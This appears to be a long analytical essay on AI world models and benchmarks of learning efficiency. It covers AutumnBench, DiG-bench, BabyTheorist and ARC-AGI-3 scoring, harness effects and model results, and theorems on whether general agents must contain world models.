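People and models explored the games differently. In a count based on distinct actions, resets made up 12.5% of people's actions, and doing nothing for a turn made up another 12.5%. The two together made up less than 7% of every model's actions. People used resets in all 43 games, while Claude 4 Sonnet used none in 31 of them.

People also tended to make similar moves before and after a reset. Warrier and colleagues compared the sequences of moves just before and just after each reset, using a measure that is 1 when they are identical. People averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. This fits the idea that people were experimenting, since repeating a run with one change is a good way to find out what that change does.

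The figures for waiting are less informative than those for resets. The human version of each game ran at three to eight frames a second, and any frame in which a person did nothing counted as waiting. People must have spent some of those frames thinking, whereas the models' games stood still while they thought. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't shown that resets cause better scores. An experiment could test this by forbidding or requiring resets.

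A lack of observations explains only part of the models' difficulty. Models generally did better in games where they had triggered more of the rules. But while exploring, Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the rules in a game's code at least once, compared with 92.5% for people, and it still solved only about a quarter of the problems, so it had evidently failed to learn many of the rules it had observed.

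*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that do computer tasks. The experimenters planted solutions where the agents could find them. The agents regularly found the solutions but rarely used them. Training may help. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), language models trained to explore before acting did better at household, science and crafting games.

Warrier and colleagues also report that models often noticed evidence against their initial rules but went on predicting from them. In one AutumnBench game, Claude 4 Sonnet inferred that the arrow keys moved a blue square, mostly in unexpected directions. Its exploration notes contain no record of waiting to see what happened. During the test, the square moved when nobody was pressing anything. Claude recorded the contradiction, looked for new patterns in the movement, and chose an answer because it seemed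 to match the places where someone had clicked.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes much the same weakness in two models from 2026, which could correctly identify what one action did and still misunderstand the game as a whole.

Warrier and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their games all take place on grids, and the three types of problem don't cover everything a world model is useful for. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. On 24 of the problems, Claude 4 Sonnet's average ranged from 6% to 26% across four versions of the prompt. No version brought any model close to the human score, but a 20-point difference is as large as most of the differences between the models in the table.

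### Results from later in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 is the most recent model with a published AutumnBench score, and AI has improved a great deal since its release. DiG-bench, a similar test from August 2026, gives a better idea of what current models can do. It consists of text games whose rules and winning conditions the player has to discover. In one, the player asks whether strings of letters satisfy a hidden rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake.

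The best model in DiG-bench's first results won 71.4% of the games. At least one person had solved each game at the first attempt. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. At its highest effort setting it won 19 of them, and it won all 21 with the help of Schema, a harness the researchers had built. (A harness is the software around a model during a test, which decides what it sees, remembers and can use.)

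Schema has the model write its understanding of a game as a program, then runs the program against everything the model has observed so far and reports any mismatch. The model can then plan by trying out moves in the program. When the model carries out a plan, Schema stops it at the first wrong prediction. At the medium effort setting, these tools raised games won from 11 to 19 and cut lives lost from 96 to 34.

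Stopping at the first wrong prediction addresses the failure to update beliefs. In a different set of games, Zeng and colleagues removed this check from Schema and tested Claude Opus 4.8. In one game, the model assumed it could reuse a refuelling station. It took 42 more actions after its first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of fuel.

The 50-point gap between Opus 4.6 and people on AutumnBench is therefore probably out of date. DiG-bench scores wins and includes no new questions about a game after it ends, but the limit on lives makes it hard to win by luck. A model that can win 19 of these games without special tools must be able to work out many unfamiliar rules.

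### Learning by watching

AutumnBench allows experiments, but people also learn a great deal by watching. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can find reusable rules by watching. The learner sees pairs of coloured grids from before and after a change. A hidden program made the change in one or more steps, each specifying which objects to change and how, such as "rotate the topmost object" or "fill the hollow one".

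The pairs look like ARC demonstrations, but ARC groups the examples that share a rule. BabyTheorist's training data doesn't indicate which pairs share a rule, what the possible steps are, or where one step ends and the next begins.

The benchmark has eight levels, with longer programs at the higher ones:

1. On reaching a level, the learner takes an entry test. If it gets at least 80% right, it skips the training for that level and moves up.
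2. Otherwise, it trains on 250,000 pairs and takes another test.
3. If it then gets at least 80%, it moves up. If not, the benchmark ends.

Each test has 10,000 problems. In each problem, the learner sees two to five pairs of "before" and "after" grids that share one hidden program, and has to apply that program to a new grid. Copying the "after" grids from memory doesn't help, because the new grid is different. The hardest version has 216 possible steps, so there are about 10 million programs of just three steps. A learner can realistically reach the higher levels only by finding the individual steps and recombining them.

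Each level is worth up to 100 points, for a maximum of 800. Baek and colleagues tested seven methods, including language models and a system designed to discover programs, and all stalled within the first two levels. A learner that fails the second level earns fewer than 80 points there, so every method must have scored below 180. The methods had trouble finding reusable steps, working out which object a step applied to, and explaining changes that combined several steps.

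This is a much worse result than GPT-6 Astra's on DiG-bench, but the two tests require different things. None of the seven methods was an agent like Schema, which writes programs and checks them. The benchmark is designed for networks that have to discover the steps from raw grids.

For Chollet's purposes, BabyTheorist has an advantage over ARC. When a network starts from random settings, the testers know exactly what experience it has had, because they supplied all of it.

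### What each test can and can't detect

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, list fragmented evaluation among the field's persistent problems. The tests do measure quite different things:

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in a fixed environment | Failure to reach the goal | That the agent memorised a route or got lucky |
| Physical video | Predictions that break familiar physical laws | Whether the system can learn new rules or act on its predictions |
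| BabyTheorist | Whether a learner can recombine rules it found by watching | Whether it can design an experiment |
| AutumnBench | Whether an agent can answer new questions about an environment it has explored | How much exploration the agent needed |

If two causes always occur together, such as the tile and a timer in the winning run, an agent has trouble telling them apart by watching alone, but it can do so simply by trying another route.

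Planning problems can expose errors that a test of single predictions would miss, because the errors add up over several moves. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares planners in a small simulated world. A planner with an exact program of the world scored 7.5, a simple rule of thumb with no model scored 5.0, random actions scored 3.8, and a planner that relied on a language model's predictions scored 0. The last score may exaggerate the effect of prediction errors, since the language model was so slow that its planner looked only two moves ahead instead of three, and some of the model's replies weren't valid predictions.

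AutumnBench includes both prediction and planning, which should make its results easier to interpret. An agent that predicted well but planned badly would probably have a good model and a poor search method. However, the AI models received one problem at a time, and each person saw only one type of problem. Since agents know the type before they explore, they can learn only what that type requires. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether any agent had a single model of a game that it could use for all three types. Testers could find out by letting an agent explore once before giving it all three problems.

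WorldTest also does not penalize exploration. The blue-tile room has only 45 combinations of player position and gate state, with four moves available in each. An agent could try all 180 moves, resetting whenever it needed the gate closed again, and store the results in a table. It could use the table to solve all three types of problem, and the table would count as a world model because the agent could predict and plan with it.

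Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently an agent acquires skill, so a benchmark that allows unlimited exploration and scores only the result would not measure it. An agent that worked out what a tile in a room does in a dozen moves would get the same score as one that tried everything, though it would probably learn a second room much faster. The fixed budget of attempts that Ying and colleagues suggest would separate the two agents, and so would counting their actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

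## ARC-AGI-3: scoring how efficiently an agent works out an unknown game

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It is a set of small video games that come without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs to work each one out.

The benchmark combines the two views of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Modelling means building a world model, the ability LeCun cares about most. The scoring, however, follows Chollet and depends only on the levels an agent completes and the actions it uses. Unlike in WorldTest, the testers never ask the agent about the rules.

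A good world model should still raise the score, because a player who can predict what a key does doesn't need to press it to find out. The action count is therefore evidence of a world model, but only indirect evidence.

### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. The player can press any of five keys, press an undo key or click on any square, and each game uses some of these actions. After each action the player sees a new grid, sometimes with a short animation first. Nothing moves between actions, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage. The prompt for AI models doesn't define winning. It begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

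*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a typical game, cd82, in which the player has to reproduce a target picture by moving paint droppers around a canvas and choosing colours. A new player has to discover all of this, including which part of the screen is the target. The games have codes for names so that the names give no clues.

Each game has several levels, and the 25 public games have 183 in total. The first level is an easy introduction that random play sometimes wins. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so players who understand the rules have a growing advantage over those who passed the earlier levels without understanding them.

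The designers tried to ensure that neither special knowledge nor luck would help much. They allowed only Core Knowledge and ruled out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They avoided similarities to existing video games and used the program-length test described earlier to check that the new games differed from one another. They also ran programs that made up to a million random moves, and accepted a level after the introduction only if random play would win it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

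Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are in a semi-private set that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 are in a private set for its competition. The hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones. This guards against training on large numbers of similar tasks, which may have raised scores on the earlier ARC benchmarks.

### What the human testers managed

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. People had one attempt at each game they played and received no instructions. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

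ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans. At least one person has solved each game, but most people don't solve most games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten testers finished the game r11l, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

### From actions to a score

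ARC Prize calls its measure relative human action efficiency (RHAE). The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people did so, the baseline is the slower of the middle two. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* then uses two formulas:

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

game score = sum of (level number × level score) ÷ sum of all level numbers

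An uncompleted level scores 0. Thinking, taking notes and running code don't count as actions. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

In this invented game of five levels, the agent plays as efficiently as people at first, then takes twice as many actions, and never finishes the last level:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Level number × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
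| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The level numbers add up to 15, so the game score is 4.75 ÷ 15, or about 32%. The game score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of that total. If this agent hadn't completed the last level, it could have scored at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, however quickly it played the others.

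Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. Suppose the blue-tile room were a level and the human baseline were 16 actions. An agent that tried all 180 possible moves before leaving would score less than 1%. But the official test would stop it after 80 actions, because agents get only five times the human median on each level.

ARC Prize loosened the scoring after the preview. The baseline had been the second-best person's result, which could depend on one lucky choice. No level could earn more than 100%, so a player who missed the baseline on one level could not get a full score, even by beating it easily on all the others. The maximum for a level is now 115%, so good levels can make up for a poor one. An agent that earned the maximum on the first four of five levels could take almost 20% more actions than people on the last and still score 100% for the game.

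The paper is inconsistent about this maximum. In the version of 20 April 2026, the text limits a level's score to 115%, but the formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. An agent that used far fewer actions than people on four levels but twice as many on the fifth would score 85% under the text's rule and 96.5% under the formula. ARC Prize's scoring guide gives the same limit as the text, and Lehmann and colleagues calculate scores the same way.

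A score of 100% is higher than the average person would get, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, and up to half of those who completed it were slower than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

In Chollet's terms, the action count measures experience much more directly than the scores on the earlier ARC benchmarks do. Like those scores, it does not account for priors.

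### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table shows results on the semi-private games with the two harnesses that ARC Prize now uses. The standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every model. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

| Model | Date | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
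| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

At launch, no frontier model scored above 0.5%. Lehmann and colleagues collected most of the later scores on the standard harness. The 70.3% figure is from ARC Prize, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but it must be the Provider Adapter, since no model had scored above 81.2% on the standard harness.

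When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores come from different harnesses and that TNW had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still an eightfold rise in two months.

The harness can also change which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness and trails it by 2 on the other.

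Costs have fallen quickly too. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run cost about $75 per game, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.4% for about $27 per game. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### What the harness lets a model remember

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July puzzled OpenAI. Its researchers looked at how the model had played and found two problems with the harness that was standard at the time.

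The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the short replies it had written with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so the model could see at most about 42 grids. On a long level, it would lose the results of its early experiments.

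OpenAI reran the public games with settings that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that a benchmark should use these settings because the company trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

ARC Prize kept the interface minimal so that every model would face the same conditions, and because it worried that a harness might contain its designers' own solutions. If people write strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games into a harness, the score partly measures the designers' intelligence, which is the same objection Chollet made to Deep Blue. ARC Prize also holds that a future general AI should be able to solve the games without such help.

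*ARC-AGI-3* supports this with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses while looking at only three of the games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. The paper concludes that gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. However, neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games, so the example shows that the gains carried over unevenly, and in one case almost completely.

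OpenAI's settings were also a different matter from a purpose-built harness. Chollet accepted this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that are available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company's model runs with different settings. (The headline's claim about Opus 5 is itself doubtful, because it compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with a score of 30.2% on the semi-private ones.)

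ARC Prize has reported both kinds of result since September. Its table for GPT-6 Astra shows how much memory matters. The model scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, but only 62.7% using the standard harness at maximum effort. Differences of a point or two mean little, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

OpenAI had the better argument about what the model could do. The human testers remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, so a test that denies a model this memory doesn't compare the two fairly. The standard harness remains useful for the narrower question of how well a model decides what to write down when its notes are all it will have later.

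### How models failed in the spring

Before the scores rose, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. Three kinds of failure came up repeatedly.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without seeing what it was for. In the painting game cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth action that one key rotated the container and another applied paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to aim the container and then paint the target picture.

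Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about finding the right combination of key features, as the arcade game Breakout. These mistakes wasted actions because the models then tested rules from the other game.

The third failure was winning a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite this mistake, but the next one required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking on the targets. This is a good reason to give later levels more weight, as the scoring formula does.

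Opus 4.7 quickly settled on theories that were often false, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect that the game depends on, then returned to guesses that it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

ARC Prize took these failures as evidence about the models' ability to form world models. OpenAI's later findings suggest another explanation for at least some of them. An agent that loses its reasoning after every move would also keep returning to questions it had already settled. GPT-5.5's reasoning is harder still to interpret because ARC Prize had to obtain it from a separate run with a different setup.

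### How GPT-6 Astra played

GPT-6 Astra's notes show much more of what the four abilities were meant to involve. In s5i5, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured bars, Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" in a notation it had invented, with 8 and 10 standing for colours. In another game, Astra recorded the turn, the character's position, what the character was carrying and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and compact.

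With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Frontier models usually played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out a game. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI systems, because a system might solve a game but explore far more than a person would.

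### Whether it helps to write the model down

Astra's notes don't show that it won *because* it had an explicit model. To test whether explicit models help, researchers have built harnesses in which the model of the game is a separate program.

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues also tested on DiG-bench, takes this furthest. It lets the language model plan only with a program that reproduces every observation so far, and it can look for an action whose result would distinguish between two explanations.

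Lehmann and colleagues report that Schema scored 98.98% on the public games. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, Claude Fable 5 replayed every game with a score below 80, and the researchers kept the better attempt. Such retries can only raise a score, so the figure isn't comparable with a score from a single attempt. It also doesn't show what the program contributed, because there was no run without one.

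*Tycho* is more informative on this point because it compares four ways of using the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. In every version, the player had a complete record of the game so far, a place to keep notes and the ability to run code. The versions differed in who wrote a program of the game and when:

| Version | Who writes the program | Score | Levels completed, of 183 | Correct predictions | Cost |
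|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | Nobody | 79.1% | 157 | – | $6,110 |
| Single | The player, if it chooses | 85.4% | 162 | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| Orchestrator | A second agent, when the player asks | 88.5% | 166 | 16.2% | $6,510 |
| Trigger | A second agent, mainly after errors | 83.1% | 162 | 88.1% | $9,020 |

All three versions with a program scored higher than the one without. But each version ran only once, and only the Orchestrator's lead over direct play was clear when the researchers checked whether it depended on the mix of games.

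The Trigger version had by far the most accurate programs but scored lowest of the three versions that used programs. One reason is that a program can predict every movement in a game without identifying the goal. In sk48, the Orchestrator built an accurate simulator of a gripper and blocks but guessed wrong about the arrangement the game required. The simulator made it easier to plan for wrong goals, and the Orchestrator took 314 actions pursuing one after another without completing a level.

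Lehmann and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough for good play, and the sk48 case supports this well. The comparison of scores is weaker evidence. Trigger's program was in working order before only 52% of actions, and in five games Trigger used up its allowance of language-model calls. It may have lost points because repairs took so much effort, not because accuracy was of little use. Lehmann and colleagues also cite a different comparison in which exact checking scored best in all four settings, though at the highest cost.

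In a later run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used a program to discover that it had misunderstood a game's rules. In ka59, the player has to move pieces into sockets using pistons, and the agent had assumed that all pistons extend downwards. Its program searched all 6,888 positions it could reach under that rule and found no way to win, so the rule had to be wrong. The agent then guessed that a piston extends away from whatever it is attached to. It made a plan whose early moves would also test the guess, and finished the level in 45 actions, against a human baseline of 132. Without the search, it could have spent many actions looking for a solution that was impossible under its first assumption.

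The largest difference in the study, though, is between the standard harness and Tycho without a program of the game. On the same public games, Opus 4.8 scores 4.8% with the standard harness and 79.1% with Tycho's records, notes and tools. Adding a program brought at most another 9 points. The version called "no world model" may also have had one in another form, since the player could describe the rules in its notes or write its own code. The study therefore measures the value of maintaining a separate, testable program, but can't show how an agent would do without any model.

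In November, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models and three runs of each version. The agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 games, and every version averaged at least 98.7%, so the scores no longer distinguished the versions. Writing programs still saved some actions. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra wrote programs when they had the option, and used 2% to 6% fewer actions than without them. The two Claude models almost never wrote programs unless the harness required it. When required to, they used 6% to 14% fewer actions at about three times the cost.

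All of these Tycho results come from the public games, and the researchers developed their harness on five of those games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize describes them as harder in its testing policy. Scores on the standard harness fit the paper's description better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.8% and 1.5%. The near-perfect public scores may therefore overstate how well these systems would do on unfamiliar games.

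Action counts also don't measure the work done between actions. In the last level of ka59, the agents took only three actions during a long period of analysis, then completed the level with 88 more in quick succession. Claude Opus 5 finished the public games with 61% fewer actions than the human baselines, but Lehmann and colleagues estimate that it used between 45 and 730 times as much energy as a human brain would have. Chollet's basic formula also leaves out energy use.

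### Competition entries

Elaborate harnesses are less practical in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where entries have to run on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $850,000 in prizes, including $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%. The winning entry in the 2025 preview competition scored 12.58% with a network that learned which actions would change the screen. The runner-up scored 6.71%, and both entries relied on trying as many actions as possible.

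Tufa Labs, the company that won the preview, had changed its approach by the first milestone of the 2026 competition, where its entry, the Duck, was one of three winners. Faisal describes the Duck as running a 27-billion-parameter language model that writes code as it plays and chooses its own way to represent each game. The other two winners' models only chose the next action. Tufa Labs reported that its handmade tools did more harm than good, and that its gains came from better models and from letting the model see images as well as text.

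### What ARC Prize concludes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced in September that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency and called the result meaningful progress towards generalization. It did not accept that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

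ARC Prize's reason is that the test is narrow. The same action in the same state always has the same result, every game has a definite end, and all the games share one format. Little outside the benchmark is this orderly. ARC Prize had already expressed this reservation at launch, when it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

It has nevertheless had to give up one of its arguments. When it published the human results, it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and called the data "the receipt" for that claim. The gap between people and machines on these games was enormous then but has since closed, so anyone who wants to show that people still learn more efficiently needs evidence from other tasks.

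ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. These tests may need a different measure. Counting actions works for a game because everyone who finishes reaches the same goal, but two people who each invent something have usually done different tasks.

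## Whether general skill requires a world model

ARC-AGI-3 counts an agent's actions and doesn't require the agent to state the rules of a game. If every agent with sufficiently general skill must contain a world model, a good test of general skill is also an indirect test for world models, and the two views of intelligence differ much less. The claim that world models are necessary is one of three that people make for them. Researchers have been trying to prove it mathematically since at least 1970.

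### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. For example, a cow's nervous system keeps its blood at a nearly constant temperature when cold air blows past. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of outcomes, making them as predictable as possible.

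Their title became a slogan, but the proof supports a narrower claim:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes.
2. It could shift towards the response that leads to the more common outcome, which would make outcomes more predictable. It was therefore not optimal after all.
3. So all of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome.
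4. The simplest optimal regulator uses only one of those responses.

The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its responses follow from the system's states. They acknowledge that more complicated regulators can be optimal without being models.

This is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that responds to every state the same way meets the definition. So does one that copies its input, as Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so it never has to infer anything.

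Wentworth describes conditions under which the best regulator must build a model. The regulator receives information in two stages and is penalized for storing anything from the first. The second stage determines which of many problems it has to solve. Because it must choose what to store before the problem is set, the best regulator stores everything that could matter for any of the problems and nothing else. If the problems are varied enough, its memory will contain only the probability of each state of the system, given the information from the first stage. WorldTest has a similar structure, because agents explore before they learn which problem they will face.

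Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. This includes a doorstop, which can be interpreted as having one belief that never changes: that everything is as it should be. Success at one task is therefore poor evidence of an interesting model, because some tasks need hardly any knowledge.

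### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can achieve many different goals. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, make four main assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The rules don't change over time.
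- The agent can see the complete state.

The blue-tile room breaks one of these assumptions because the gate stays open once opened. The room would qualify if resetting it counted as an action.

A goal is a series of subgoals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot will compare its chances of completing each option and choose the more likely one.

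On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

### Reading the rules from an agent's choices

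Suppose an observer gives a player in the blue-tile room a choice of two goals. The player can step up first, and then the gate must open the first time the player steps on the tile. Or the player can step right first, and then the gate must stay shut the first time the player steps on the tile. Only the first goal is possible, so a competent player steps up. The observer can infer what the tile does from that step alone.

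The method also works when the rules involve chance. In this variant, the tile opens the gate only 70% of the time, and the gate closes whenever the player returns to the start. The observer offers a choice between "step up first, then open the gate on at most k of ten attempts" and "step right first, then open it on more than k". The player can't change the tile's odds of opening the gate, so the only real decision is which result to bet on.

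| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Up |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Up |

The player switches from right to up when k reaches 7, so the observer can estimate that the tile works 7 times out of 10 without having to watch any attempts. An observer can recover all the environment dynamics by asking about every state, action and outcome in this way.

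An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, because the two options are almost equally good near the switching point. More attempts give a more precise estimate, but they also make the goal deeper. Ten attempts require a depth of 21: one subgoal for the opening step, and two for each attempt. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

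For an outcome with a true probability of 50%, the formula gives these limits:

| Failure rate δ | Largest error at depth 21 | Largest error at depth 201 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.158 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.071 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.158 |

If an agent has a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 21, the estimate drawn from its choices could be anything from 0 to 1. But if it keeps the same failure rate at depth 201, the estimate is as reliable as one drawn from a perfect agent at depth 21. Even a mediocre agent must therefore contain fairly accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals.

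Rare events are an exception. If an outcome has a probability of 1%, a perfect agent at depth 201 can be off by up to about 1 percentage point, so it could behave as if the event never happened. In a game without chance, however, every probability is 0 or 1 and the largest error is zero.

### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The formula gives no useful limit for goals with a single subgoal. Richens and colleagues prove separately that when an agent has to achieve each goal with its next action, it can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Its choices would also be right in any world where every action has the same chance of producing a given effect, whatever that chance is.

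This result is partly compatible with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model. An agent that only has to react to what is in front of it can keep looking at the world instead of predicting it. But in the either-or goals, the agent has to commit to one option with its first step, before it can see how any attempt turns out.

### An experiment with known models

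Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents explored it at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps. The method then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error over ten agents for each amount of exploration:

| Steps of exploration | Error at depth 10 | Error at depth 600 |
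|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Each action had at most five possible outcomes, so their probabilities averaged at least 0.2. Errors of 0.155 or more are therefore large, while an error of 0.031 is fairly small. Deeper goals made little difference after only 500 steps, because asking more questions can't recover accurate rules from an agent that hasn't learned them.

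Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates. Even so, the average error shrank at about the predicted rate as agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests the method can work for agents that are good on average, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A more serious limitation of the experiment is that its agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its exploration and used them to plan. The results show that an observer can recover a model that the researchers deliberately included. They don't test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without an explicit model will contain one anyway.

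### One task in a changing world

An earlier theorem concerns agents that keep the same task while their environment changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where every patient has received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients. To judge their risk well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

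Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes nearly the best decisions after a large enough range of such changes, an observer can recover an approximate causal model from those decisions. The proof again looks for the point at which the agent's best choice switches. The two theorems make different assumptions:

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment | The goal |
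| What the agent does | Makes a decision that doesn't affect the environment | Takes a series of actions that change the environment |
| What the agent can see | Possibly only part of the environment, but it knows what has changed | The complete state |
| What an observer can recover | Which variables cause which, and with what probabilities | The probability of each next state |
| Exceptions | A few finely balanced tasks | None, if the assumptions hold |

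Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments takes more knowledge than achieving new goals. Suppose a lamp in the blue-tile room lights up just as the gate opens. A player who knows only that the two happen together can still achieve any goal in the room. But if someone removes the bulb, the player also needs to know whether the light opened the gate. A test that changes the rules can therefore reveal causal knowledge that a test with new goals would not.

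### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues prove that a policy contains a world model, but not that the policy uses it in any specific way. For example, an enormous table could list the right action for every goal and every history in the blue-tile room. An observer could recover the room's rules from the actions it lists for either-or goals, even though the table never predicts anything.

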